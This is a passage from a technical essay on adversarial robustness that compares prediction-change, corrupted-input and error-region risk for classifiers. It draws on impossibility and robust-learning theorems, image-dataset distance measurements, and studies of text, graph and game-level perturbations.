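Researchers normally report robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy, as RobustBench does. This answers the objection about constant and stably wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier would have a PC of zero but an ordinary accuracy of 10%, so no reader would mistake it for a good model. On unbalanced data, such as the fraud example, the evaluator also has to report results for each class.

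Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal over-robustness, because over-robustness causes errors on images that such a test set doesn't contain. All six classifiers in the main comparison by Tramèr and colleagues were 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

The other part of the defence is that evaluators usually choose budgets too small to change the true label. This answers the objection about over-robustness, because keeping the original label is correct if the true label stays the same within the budget. It doesn't justify how PC treats wrong predictions, since a constant classifier has a PC of zero even at small budgets.

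The MNIST results are compatible with this defence. A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10, and 0.4 is close to 0.5, where every ball contains the same grey image. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at such large budgets. They expect the same conflict on other datasets once networks become strongly robust on them. Their results also suggest that training at small budgets can do harm, since even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with the raters less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by larger amounts. A network's low CI at 0.1 may be accurate for that budget, and the network may still be more over-robust at 0.3.

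Experiments are needed to determine how often true labels change at the usual budgets for photographs, but for some kinds of data even the smallest possible budget can change some true labels. An adversary who alters a graph must change at least one link, and at K = 0.1 one changed link is enough to change the true label of 14.3% of the nodes.

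## Do the impossibility and learning theorems depend on the definition?

Some theorems prove that, in certain high-dimensional spaces, a small change can turn almost any input into a failure, whatever the classifier. Whether this makes adversarial examples unavoidable, as people often conclude, depends on how failure is defined. A perfect classifier is exempt under error-region risk (ER) but not under prediction-change risk (PC) or corrupted-input risk (CI).

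The definitions also differ in how many examples a learner needs. Under ER, a perfect classifier always exists, but finding it may take exponentially many examples. Under CI, a learner can get close to the lowest achievable risk with far fewer examples, but that risk may be high.

### Concentration of measure

The impossibility theorems depend on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set with probability at least one half lies within a small distance of almost every point.

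In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and fewer than 1% have more than 5,117. So at most 117 flips are enough to bring 99% of strings down to 5,000 ones or fewer, even though two random strings typically differ in about 5,000 positions.

The same is true of any other half of the strings. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that Hamming balls grow the least of all sets of a given size when you add every string within a given number of flips. The strings with at most 5,000 ones form a Hamming ball around the string of zeros, so at least as many strings are within 117 flips of any other half.

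Smaller sets also expand quickly as more flips are allowed. The strings with at most about 4,884 ones make up 1% of the total. Half of all strings are within 117 flips of this set, and 99% are within 234.

### What expands under each definition

Under ER, the set that expands is the error region. Diochnos and colleagues apply Harper's result to it in their 2018 paper. One flip adds at least as many strings to the error region as it would add to a Hamming ball of the same size. The enlarged region is then at least as large as the enlarged ball, so the same argument covers the next flip. After r flips, the region is at least as large as a ball whose radius has grown by r. For large n, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ′ is therefore at most about

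r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

Raising the risk from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n bit flips, or 117 when n is 10,000, and raising it from 1% to 99% takes twice as many. A looser bound of 1.52√n flips for reaching 50% holds for every n.

Higher accuracy raises these numbers only slowly. If the classifier is wrong on one string in a million instead of one in a hundred, the bound for 10,000 bits rises from 117 flips to about 238. If it is wrong on only one string, half of all strings are within 5,000 flips of that string, but flipping half the bits is not a small change. A classifier with no errors has no error region to expand, so its ER is zero at every budget.

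Under PC, the proof expands sets of inputs grouped by their predicted label. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem (their Theorem A.2) for any concentrated space, provided that no single label covers almost all inputs. They divide the labels into two groups, neither too rare. The inputs of each group expand to cover almost the whole space, so for almost every input x, the ball around x contains predictions from both groups. At least one of those predictions differs from h(x), so x is a PC failure.

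This proof doesn't use true labels, so it also holds when h is the true label function. If no true label dominates, the truth-change probability is close to 1 at the same budgets, and a perfect classifier has PC and CI close to 1.

Suppose the true label of a 10,000-bit string is 1 when more than 5,000 bits are 1, and compare three classifiers at a budget of 117 flips:

| Classifier | Standard risk | PC | CI | ER |
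|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (more than 5,000 ones) | 0 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| More than 5,001 ones | 0.8% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Always 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 99% |

The second classifier is wrong only on strings with exactly 5,001 ones, yet its ER is 98%. The general bound guarantees only about half of that, because it has to hold even for the error region that spreads most slowly. The classifier's PC and CI are almost the same as those of the ground truth.

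The theorem for PC also covers CI because PC ≤ CI. Any classifier that uses more than one label to a reasonable extent therefore has a CI close to 1. A classifier that gives nearly every input the same label is wrong about half the time if two true labels are equally common. Thus, no classifier in such a space can have a CI much below 1/2.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the PC condition. As Diochnos and colleagues describe it, the paper shows that small changes to Gaussian inputs can alter a classifier's prediction, which does not guarantee that the new prediction is wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that the proofs also work for ER. The geometry is the same for both. If each of 10,000 coordinates has variance 1, an input typically has length about 100, and at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of any set that has 1% of the probability.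 This result applies to ER when the set is an error region, and to prediction changes when it is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the ER result to many other spaces, including spheres, cubes and random permutations. The result also holds for any list of independently drawn symbols, whatever their distributions. With 10,000 symbols, their inequality guarantees that about 230 changes are enough to raise a 1% error to 50%. This bound is weaker than the earlier 117, which requires the symbols to be fair coin flips.

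### Which adversarial examples are unavoidable?

The ER theorem shows that, in a concentrated space, a classifier with a noticeable error rate has errors close to almost every input. Unlike the PC theorem, it guarantees that the prediction at the changed input is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the input still belongs to its original class. In the majority example, the adversary can usually change the true label with the same 117 flips, so some of the errors occur because the true label changed and the prediction didn't.

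This matters for photographs, where people are most interested in changes that preserve the true label. Suppose a collection has ten equally common classes, and the permitted changes can alter the true label of only 1% of the images. Five of the classes make up half of the collection. Expanding this half by the budget adds only images whose true label can change, so at least 49% of the collection remains outside the expanded set. The collection as a whole is therefore not concentrated at this budget, and the general ER theorem applies only to classifiers with a standard risk above 49%. A theorem that relies on concentration of the whole distribution cannot explain why accurate image classifiers fail under changes that people barely notice.

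Concentration within each class could still explain it. In *Adversarial Spheres*, the two classes are spheres far enough apart that small changes keep the true label, but each sphere is concentrated on its own. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere (radius 1) wrong, half of that sphere's points are within about 0.10 of an error, while the outer sphere is 0.3 away. Those errors are on the inner sphere, so moving to one doesn't change the true class, and a correctly classified point near one counts as a failure under all three definitions.

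Whether real images behave like this is an empirical question. Diochnos and colleagues state that the proven bounds do not cover image distributions, and in 2019 they pointed to a newer method for estimating the concentration of such distributions from samples. Even if real images do behave like this, that would show only that nearby errors exist, not how to find them.

### How many examples does a learner need?

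Learning theory usually studies probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner sees m random labelled examples and must, with high probability, output a classifier whose risk is below a chosen level. The robust version replaces the standard risk with ER or CI.

Diochnos and colleagues point out that the true rule has zero ER at every budget, so a problem that has a perfect solution still has one under ER. The learner has to find a classifier that also matches the true rule on inputs that don't occur in the data. In the earlier example with inputs at 0 and 3 on a line, a classifier was right about every input that occurred and still had an ER of 1/2.

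Diochnos and colleagues prove that finding the true rule can take exponentially many examples when the rule is a half-space, which divides the space with a flat surface and gives each side one label. Without an adversary, the number of examples needed to learn a half-space grows only polynomially with the dimension n. But if the inputs are Gaussian and the adversary can change them by a fraction ρ of their typical length, robust learning under ER takes at least 2^(k·ρ²·n) examples for some constant k. This holds even if the learner is allowed to fail in 49% of attempts and an ER of 90% counts as success.

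The proof combines a standard argument about missing data with concentration:

1. Choose two half-spaces that disagree on only 1/(100m) of the inputs. With a probability of at least 99%, none of the m examples falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true.
2. Whatever the learner outputs in that case, it is wrong on at least 1/(200m) of the inputs under one of the two rules.
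3. Concentration expands this small error region until it reaches 99% of the inputs. The distance required grows only with the square root of the logarithm of m.

For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, training on a million examples leaves an error region with probability about 5 in a billion. A change of length about 8.1 is enough to move 99% of inputs into that region, compared with a typical input length of 100. With a million times more data, the required change rises only to about 10.1.

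Diochnos and colleagues extend the result to at least half of all half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre, so the hard cases are not rare.

The problem is worse if the adversary can also tamper with the training data by deleting every example on which the two rules disagree. If they disagree on a fraction λ of the inputs, this removes only about that fraction of the data, and the learner can never tell the rules apart. Diochnos and colleagues show that λ can be as small as one over any fixed power of n. The resulting error is small, but however much data the learner has, a later attack with a budget of roughly √n, on a scale where typical inputs have length n, still raises ER almost to 1.

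### Why learning looks easier under corrupted-input risk

Earlier results under CI are much more favourable. Diochnos and colleagues cite Attias and colleagues (2018) and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), who show that in natural settings, if a robust classifier exists, a learner can find one with only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning requires.

An ordinary training set contains the labels needed to measure corrupted-input (CI) risk but not those needed to measure error-region (ER) risk. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and colleagues that minimising the robust loss on a sample of polynomial size is enough for robust learning.

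The other reason is that the guarantee is relative. Diochnos and colleagues note that these results aim to get close to the best robust classifier, but it is unclear how good that classifier is. In the half-space example, a change of 8 can alter the true label of practically every input. If the two labels are equally common, no classifier has a CI noticeably below 1/2, and a learner can match the best classifier without looking at any data by always returning the same label. Under ER, a perfect classifier exists for the same problem, but it is out of the learner's reach.

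This caveat mostly disappears when the permitted changes never alter the true label. The true rule then has a CI of zero, so if the learner can choose that rule, a classifier whose CI is close to the best achievable has a low CI in absolute terms. Diochnos and colleagues leave open what other conditions allow a learner to achieve a low CI.

### Learning without knowing the distribution

PAC learning normally requires a method that works for every distribution of inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that under ER no such method exists for any nontrivial class of rules on bit strings, even if the adversary can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. A class is trivial if it contains at most two rules and they disagree on every string.

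Two rules that agree on 110 but disagree on 111 illustrate the difficulty. If nearly all the probability lies on 110, the learner almost never sees an example that separates the rules. It still has to predict some label for 111, and that label is wrong under one of the rules. If that rule is the true one, ER is close to 1, because one flip turns 110 into 111. Gourdeau and colleagues give every string some probability in their proof, which rules out the objection that the strings that separate the rules never occur.

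The same distribution is easy under CI, because a classifier that gives every string the label of 110 has a CI close to zero under either rule. But other cases are impossible under CI. In the earlier two-point example, no classifier has a CI below 1/2 if the two labels are equally common. In the ER case, by contrast, a good classifier exists but the data do not identify it.

### The logarithmic threshold for conjunctions

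Some rules can be robustly learned under ER if the distribution is known to be uniform. For monotone conjunctions, the AND rules used earlier, Gourdeau and colleagues find that a learner can succeed with polynomially many examples if the budget grows no faster than log n, but that no learner can if it grows faster. The positive result also holds for other distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

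The negative result uses two long conjunctions that have no bits in common. Each returns 1 so rarely that, with probability at least 1/2, every training label is 0 under both. But in about half of all strings, at least half of a given conjunction's bits are already 1. The adversary can flip the rest to 1, so that this conjunction returns 1 while the other usually still returns 0. Any classifier is then wrong about the resulting string under one of the two conjunctions.

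The earlier FIND-S experiments with a 20-bit true rule are an example of this.

The next table shows why small budgets are different. It uses strings of n = 100 bits, so the base-2 logarithm of n is about 6.6. The second column estimates how much data FIND-S needs to recover the rule exactly, and the third and fourth give the ER of a classifier that always returns 0.

| Bits in the true rule | Examples needed | ER of "always 0", 7 flips | ER of "always 0", 25 flips | Lowest possible CI, one flip or more |
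|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few dozen | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | About 12 million | 13% | 100% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | About 10¹⁶ | 0.00001% | 56% | Below 10⁻¹³% |

When the adversary can flip seven bits, a learner can recover short rules from a modest amount of data. It does not need to recover long ones, because the adversary can hardly ever make them return 1. Rules of intermediate length need a lot of data, but still an amount polynomial in n. When the adversary can flip 25 bits, the 50-bit rule causes errors for most strings, and no realistic training set would reveal it.

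The last column follows from the pairing argument used for parity functions. Each string on which the rule returns 1 is paired with the string that differs from it only in the rule's first bit, so for a rule of k bits the CI of any classifier is at least 1/2^k. "Always 0" achieves this minimum for every monotone conjunction and every budget of at least one flip. Under CI, a learner can therefore match the best classifier for every rule in this class without any data.

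Which rules count as difficult also depends on whether risk is defined as CI or ER. A one-bit rule is trivial to learn exactly, but every classifier for it has a CI of at least 50%. A 50-bit rule is practically impossible to learn from random examples, but a classifier built without any information about the rule has a CI of almost zero.

The logarithmic threshold is far below the √n budgets in the concentration theorems. For strings of a million bits, the base-2 logarithm of n is about 20, while 1.17√n is 1,170. A much weaker adversary is enough for the learning result because it needs only one rule that defeats the learner, whereas the concentration bound applies to every rule and every classifier with a given error rate.

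### Label queries and computing time

Membership queries, which let the learner request labels for strings it chooses, remove the shortage of information. For a 50-bit conjunction on 100-bit strings, the learner can use 100 queries instead of the 10¹⁶ random examples. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that any class whose rules a learner can identify exactly is also robustly learnable under ER, because the learner then has the true rule.

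Queries do not lower the minimum CI. For parity functions, n queries bring ER down to zero, but the minimum CI is still 1/2. The case for ER is therefore stronger for someone who can query labels, for example by asking human annotators about altered inputs, than the results about random examples suggest. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that being correct throughout a ball may be too strong a requirement for a learner with only random examples, and they propose studying learners with queries.

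Some problems remain hard for computational reasons under either definition. Gourdeau and colleagues start from any learning problem that no efficient algorithm can solve. They copy each input bit 2k + 1 times and add the correct label as a final bit. With k = 1, the string 101 with label 0 becomes 111 000 111 0. The true rule for the new strings takes a majority vote within each block, applies the original rule to the result and ignores the last bit.

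An ordinary learner can read the last bit and make no errors on the data. An adversary with a budget of k flips can change that bit, so a robust learner must work out the label from the rest of the string, which means solving the original hard problem. If the original problem is hard even with membership queries, so is robust learning of the new one.

A learner with unlimited computing time needs no more examples than for the original problem, so the number of examples is not the obstacle. The definition is not the obstacle either, because CI and ER are equal here. Since k flips can't overturn a majority among 2k + 1 copies, the true label of every string that occurs stays the same throughout its ball. A classifier that reads only the last bit has a standard risk of zero, but with a budget of one flip its CI and ER are both 1.

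## When is each risk a good approximation?

Corrupted-input risk (CI) is close to error-region risk (ER) when changes within the budget rarely alter the true label. Prediction-change risk (PC) is close to ER only if the classifier is also rarely wrong about unchanged inputs. The true labels of photographs probably rarely change at the usual budgets, but those of text, graphs and game levels can change often.

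For some purposes, CI or PC is the right quantity to measure, and it doesn't matter how closely it approximates ER. For example, someone who has to recover a message from a damaged copy needs a low CI, whatever the ER.

### Exact agreement and error bounds

Diochnos and colleagues state two conditions in their 2018 paper:

- Truth proximity: the true label is the same throughout the ball, so c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B_r(x).
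- Initial correctness: the classifier is right about the original input, so h(x) = c(x).

If truth proximity holds at x, then c(x′) = c(x), so comparing h(x′) with either label gives the same result, and x is a failure under both CI and ER or under neither. If initial correctness also holds, h(x) equals both labels, so PC gives the same result too.

Real data rarely meet either condition for every input, but the same argument limits the error when exceptions are rare. CI and ER can disagree only about inputs whose true label changes somewhere in the ball. The probability of such an input is the truth-change probability T_r, so

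|CI − ER| ≤ T_r

PC and ER can disagree only about inputs that violate at least one of the conditions. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities, so

|PC − ER| ≤ T_r + standard risk

Suppose a classifier has a standard risk of 5% and a measured CI of 40%, and T_r is 1%. ER then lies between 39% and 41%. PC lies between 35% and 40%, because CI exceeds PC by at most the standard risk.

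The bound for PC is tighter on one side. Since PC never exceeds CI, it can exceed ER by at most T_r:

PC − T_r ≤ ER ≤ PC + T_r + standard risk

If an evaluator had measured a PC of 37% instead, ER would lie between 36% and 43%. When true labels rarely change, a high PC therefore implies a high ER. The evaluator can conclude little about ER from a low PC without also measuring the standard risk.

These bounds cannot be improved without more information. The true label function attains the first bound, since its CI is T_r and its ER is zero. If no true label changes, the classifier that labels every cat or dog a ship attains the second.

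The bounds limit the absolute error, so they are less useful when the risk itself is small. With a T_r of 1%, a CI of 2% allows an ER anywhere from 1% to 3%. Comparisons between classifiers also need care, because the order under CI is certain to match the order under ER only if the two CI values differ by more than 2T_r. Here is a reversal with a T_r of 1%:

| | Failures where the true label is constant | CI | ER |
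|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| Second classifier | 40.5% | 41.5% | 40.5% |

On the remaining 1% of inputs, the first classifier keeps its prediction when the true label changes, and the second follows the true label.

T_r doesn't depend on the classifier, so one good estimate of it for a given dataset and budget would work for every classifier.

### Class distances in image datasets

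Researchers have often taken the distance between classes as evidence that small changes are harmless. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

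| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

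The training distance for SVHN leaves out three of its 73,257 images: two identical images with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that, in that case, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class has a CI of zero. A point within r of an image is more than r from every other class, so it receives that image's label. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are also typically some distance apart.

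These measurements show that a low CI is possible on the images in the datasets, but not that T_r is small. T_r depends on the true labels of the points between the images, and the boundary between two classes can lie closer to one image than to the other. In the earlier example with inputs at 0 and 3 on a line, T_1 was 1/2 even though the balls of radius 1 did not overlap.

MNIST shows the same thing with real images. Training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. Yet raters in the study by Tramèr and colleagues gave a new label to 21% of the digits that a program had altered by at most 0.3.

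Another limitation is that the distances are measured on a sample, and adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual data and not the whole distribution, but argue that closer pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. That is a fair argument about achievable CI, but it doesn't apply to points that no dataset contains.

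*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image's nearest neighbor in a dataset can have a different label, even when the classes are well separated.

### Photographs at larger budgets

Perception gives a better argument for a small T_r. If people cannot see a change, they will normally give the changed image the same label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, apply this argument to CIFAR-10 at three budgets per pixel:

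- At 8/255 they describe the changes as imperceptible and take the label as unchanged.
- At 16/255 some altered images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. One of their frogs has begun to resemble a deer.
- At 32/255 the changes are plainly visible and in many cases alter the label a person would give.

They support this with example images, from which T_r cannot be calculated as a percentage. An invisible perturbation could also change the label of an image that was already ambiguous. Still, T_r would have to be very large to explain the failures on current benchmarks. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 RobustBench snapshot had a CI of at least 33.44% at 8/255, so even a T_r of 5% would leave its ER above 28%.

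*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training (2026)* takes a similar view of photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a small set of ImageNet photographs, people would generally still give the original label within the tested budgets, even where the networks had changed their predictions. If the original prediction was correct, such a change is a failure under all three definitions. On MNIST, one type of network changed its prediction only once the digit had become hard for a person to recognise.

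The bounds assume that every input has a true label, but an image that nobody can recognise has no clear one. The cautious solution is to count such images as label changes. This makes T_r larger, but the bound on |CI − ER| stays valid however one later labels them.

At a budget of 16/255, the choice of attack affects how well CI approximates ER. Addepalli and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to produce images that actually resemble another class. Gradient-free attacks can find strong changes that leave the original label intact. They therefore measured robustness at this budget with gradient-free attacks, so that the failures they counted were more likely to be real errors.

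Their training results fit the idea that labels start to change at this size. When they doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the ordinary accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the loss to training the network to label images that look like deer as "frog". But accuracy could also have fallen because larger changes are harder to resist even when they preserve the label.

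The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* shows four altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip, all at a distance of 240/255 from the original. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave it a rose hip, while the fourth change turns it into something else. Any budget that allows the three harmless changes therefore also allows the fourth.

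An evaluator can respond by limiting the kind of change instead of its size. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation (2026)* does this for models that answer questions about images. It allows crops around the relevant region, masks over the background, slight changes in brightness and small rotations, none of which should alter the correct answer. As a check, it removes the region that contains the evidence, which should reduce the model's support for the correct answer. T_r should be close to zero when a set of allowed changes like this one replaces the ball. This can fail because the region is chosen automatically, and a bad crop can cut out the evidence.

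### A reviewer's objection

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper by Diochnos and colleagues, one anonymous reviewer objected that ER differs from the earlier definitions only when a small change can alter the correct class, while research on adversarial examples usually concerns small changes that leave it the same.

The objection is correct for CI, where the bound |CI − ER| ≤ T_r makes it precise, but it is incomplete for PC. Even when no perturbation changes a true label, ER equals CI and exceeds PC by the probability that an input is misclassified and no perturbation changes its prediction.

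Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the data. For photographs at 8/255, the objection mostly holds, and choosing ER over CI would probably change few published results. The objection is weaker for other kinds of data.

**Text.** Attacks on text often replace words, and their budget is the number of words they may replace. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a film review, so attacks are designed to choose replacements that preserve the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested how well this works. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, then asked 378 people to label some of the altered reviews along with unaltered ones.

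The participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. If people misread both kinds equally often, the alterations changed the true label of about 22% of the texts. For the BAE and CLARE attacks, participants gave the original label to only 55.4% of the altered texts, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler they did so for 85.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts.

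This 22% is not an estimate of T_r, because the attacks were trying to fool a classifier. An adversary who wanted to reverse a review could do so far more often. But surveys like this one can give a lower bound on ER, and the evaluator needs labels only for the texts that the attack found, not for every text in the ball. If an attack finds an x′ with h(x′) ≠ c(x), and readers still give x′ the label c(x), then the classifier is wrong about x′ and x is an ER failure. So if an attack succeeds on 60% of texts and 78% of the altered texts keep their label, ER is at least about 47%.

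The result depends heavily on how one runs the survey. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers (2024)* warns that the share of texts that keep their label varies widely between papers because there is no standard procedure. In its own small check on financial news, 59% of one attack's texts and 50% of another's kept their label. An ordinary paraphrasing model preserved every label but fooled the classifier much less often.

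In fact-checking, a test may change the true label on purpose. *NumPert (2025)* edits the numbers in true claims to make them false, and measures how often language models detect this. A model that keeps answering "true" would count as stable under PC and correct under CI, but its answer is wrong for the edited claim.

**Graphs.** In the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, T_r can be large even at a middle setting (K = 2), where the features alone can correctly label 83.4% of nodes. Changing one link altered the most probable class of 4.4% of nodes, and changing four altered it for 47.0%. Both values are lower bounds on T_r because they come from only one way of changing the links. At four links, CI and ER could therefore differ by 47 points or more.

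Budgets are often much larger than four links per node. Researchers may let an attacker change a small percentage of all the links in a graph. Cora, a standard dataset, has 5,278 links, so a 5% budget allows 263 changes, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes.

The highest values of T_r come from computer game levels. In *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) define the "non-robustness" of data with the same formula as T_r. They generated 100 levels for each of four games, replaced single tiles at random, and checked whether a player could still finish the level.

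| Game | Single-tile changes that altered whether the level is solvable |
|---|---|
| Crates (pushing boxes into slots) | 78.9% |
| Cave (a maze) | 43.1% |
| Vertical (climbing) | 17.5% |
| Platform (running and jumping) | 17.1% |

The percentages are averages over changes. A level counts towards T_1 if any single-tile change alters its label, so T_1 is at least as high as these averages. For the crates game, CI could be wrong by 79 points or more with a budget of one tile. Bazzaz and Cooper point out that an ideal classifier should change its prediction when someone removes the key from a level with a locked door.

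They also compare the games with CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but by a different method, which places all the images on a two-dimensional map and counts neighbours with different labels. Distances on such a map do not correspond to pixel changes, so the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results are not evidence about T_r at 8/255.

For tabular data, T_r depends on how many cases lie near a threshold. Suppose a benefit goes to households with incomes below £20,000, and an income can change by up to £500. If 4% of households are within £500 of the threshold, T_r is 4%. This is easy to calculate because the rule is written down. If the label is a medical diagnosis, calculating T_r would require asking doctors about altered patient records, some of which might describe impossible patients.

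The same reviewer raised a separate problem with ER. If labels are partly random, c has to stand for the most probable label, which sometimes differs from the label in the dataset. The most accurate possible classifier then has an ER of zero but still makes errors on ordinary data. The noise also widens the bounds. If a share ν of the test labels differ from c, a CI measured with those labels can differ from ER by up to T_r + ν. With a ν of 2%, the ER in the first example would lie between 37% and 43%.

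### Recovering the original label

So far we have treated ER as the risk we want to measure and CI as a substitute for it. In other tasks, the label of the changed input is irrelevant, as in Feige and colleagues' example of tampered performance records.

Noisy transmission is the clearest case. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and the receiver decodes by majority vote. If noise can flip one bit, the receiver always recovers the message, and CI is zero. If it can flip two, 000 can arrive as 110, which the receiver reads as 1, and CI is 1. Someone who took the majority as the true label of every string would calculate an ER of zero and wrongly conclude that the receiver works perfectly.

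When both messages are equally likely, no receiver can have a CI below 1/2, because 110 can come from either message. This high minimum correctly shows that the channel is too noisy to carry a message, whereas in the earlier examples a high minimum was a reason to distrust the definition.

Either definition can be right for the benefit rule, even with the same records and perturbation budget. If an applicant misreports their income by £500, the correct decision still depends on their real income, so CI is the right measure. If their real income changes by £500, their entitlement can change with it, so ER is the right measure.

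ER is usually a good approximation for an online filter for hateful posts. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered post fails its purpose if readers no longer find it hateful. A filter that lets such a post through has made no mistake, but CI would count this as a failure.

When the damage is random, the words "some x′" in the definition of CI may be too strict. Wang and colleagues give the example of medical scanners whose images contain noise. One network might resist every possible change on 80% of the images but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random changes overall, even if fewer of its images are safe from a deliberate attack. Their measure keeps the comparison with c(x) but averages over the noise:

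Pr over x and random x′ of h(x′) ≠ c(x)

### Stability as the goal

PC is the right measure if an unstable answer does harm even when it is correct. Suppose a heating controller turns the boiler on below 20 °C and off above it. When the room is close to 20 °C, small temperature changes make the boiler switch on and off repeatedly. The controller has an ER of zero because it always follows the rule, but its PC is high near the threshold, which reflects a real fault. Similarly, two scans of the same exam paper should receive the same mark, whether or not the mark is right.

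Measuring PC requires no labels, so a company could also test how many of its classifier's predictions it can change on the inputs it receives each day. If it could change 12% of the predictions and knew that T_r was at most 1%, it could conclude that ER was at least 11%.

Stability can also help judge single predictions. *Robustness quantification (2025)* measures how far one can alter the probabilities inside a classifier before a particular prediction changes, and uses this as a sign of how reliable the prediction is. This method alters the classifier rather than the input, but it compares two predictions, as PC does.

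Evaluators who have labels can store the original prediction, the prediction after the perturbation and the true label for each input, then calculate either risk later. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations (2026)* examines when it is useful to keep the paired predictions for each image. Counts for each class are enough for certain reliability bounds, but responses to individual images help when deciding which images to test physically.

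### Choosing a risk

The table assumes the evaluator has already set a budget. When T_r is large or unknown, reducing the budget or allowing only label-preserving changes can make CI usable again.

| What is asked | What is known | Which risk to use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the classifier right about the changed input? | The true label of any input, from a rule, a simulator or human raters | ER |
| Is the classifier right about the changed input? | Labels of the original inputs, and a small T_r | CI, with an error of at most T_r |
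| Is the classifier right about the changed input? | No labels for these inputs, but a small T_r and a small standard risk from earlier tests | PC, with an error of at most T_r + standard risk |
| Is the classifier right about the changed input? | Labels of the original inputs, but a large or unknown T_r | Neither CI nor PC alone; collect labels for changed inputs |
| What was the label before the input was damaged? | Labels of the original inputs | CI, whatever T_r is |
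| Does the answer stay the same? | No labels needed | PC, whatever T_r and the standard risk are |

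## Do the alternative definitions avoid the odd cases?

Each alternative definition removes some of the odd cases, but none removes them all. Error-region risk (ER) gives a perfect classifier a risk of zero and counts a failure when the classifier misses a change in the true class, but it depends on the true labels of inputs that may never occur. Later proposals ignore changes that alter the true label, compare probabilities instead of labels, or adapt the budget to each input. All of them need some knowledge of the truth away from the data, and estimates of it based on training examples can be wrong.

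### Odd cases under error-region risk

Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with rules that copy a single bit. Suppose the first two bits agree in every input that occurs. "Copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2" then give all of these inputs the same label, so both have a standard risk of zero whichever is the true rule. Flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, so with a budget of one flip, each rule has an ER of 1 when the other is true.

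More data doesn't help, because every training set looks the same under both rules. As with 110 and 111 earlier, any prediction for a missing string is wrong under one of the two rules, so every classifier has an ER of at least 1/2 under at least one of them. CI has a similar problem here, because the pairs 00 and 11 are both one flip away from 01. If they are equally common, no classifier has a CI below 1/2.

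Whether the high ER is a fault depends on what the missing strings mean. If the label is defined as the value of bit 1, then 01 has a clear label, and a classifier that copies bit 2 gets it wrong. But if the label is the position of a switch and each bit is a sensor reading, 01 means only that one sensor has failed, and the string has no correct label of its own. Photographs raise the same difficulty. The pixel-by-pixel average of a photograph of a boat and one of a dog is a picture of neither, but ER requires a true label for it if it lies in a ball.

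Where such labels exist, someone has to supply them. In the two-bit example, one label query for a string with unequal bits is enough, but in general the queries must cover the whole perturbation ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* studies a learner that can ask whether its classifier agrees with the true rule throughout a region around a training example. Some methods work for every distribution when the region is as large as the ball, but for many classes of rules no method does when the region is smaller.

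Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that CI can be zero while ER is positive, as in the earlier example with inputs at 0 and 3 on a line. The same can happen with bits. Suppose the only inputs are 000 and 111, the true rule copies bit 1, and the classifier takes a majority vote. One flip never changes the majority, so CI is zero. Flipping bit 1 changes the true label but not the majority, so ER is 1. If the strings are instead repeated copies of a one-bit message, as in the earlier transmission example, the majority vote gives the receiver the correct message despite one flip.

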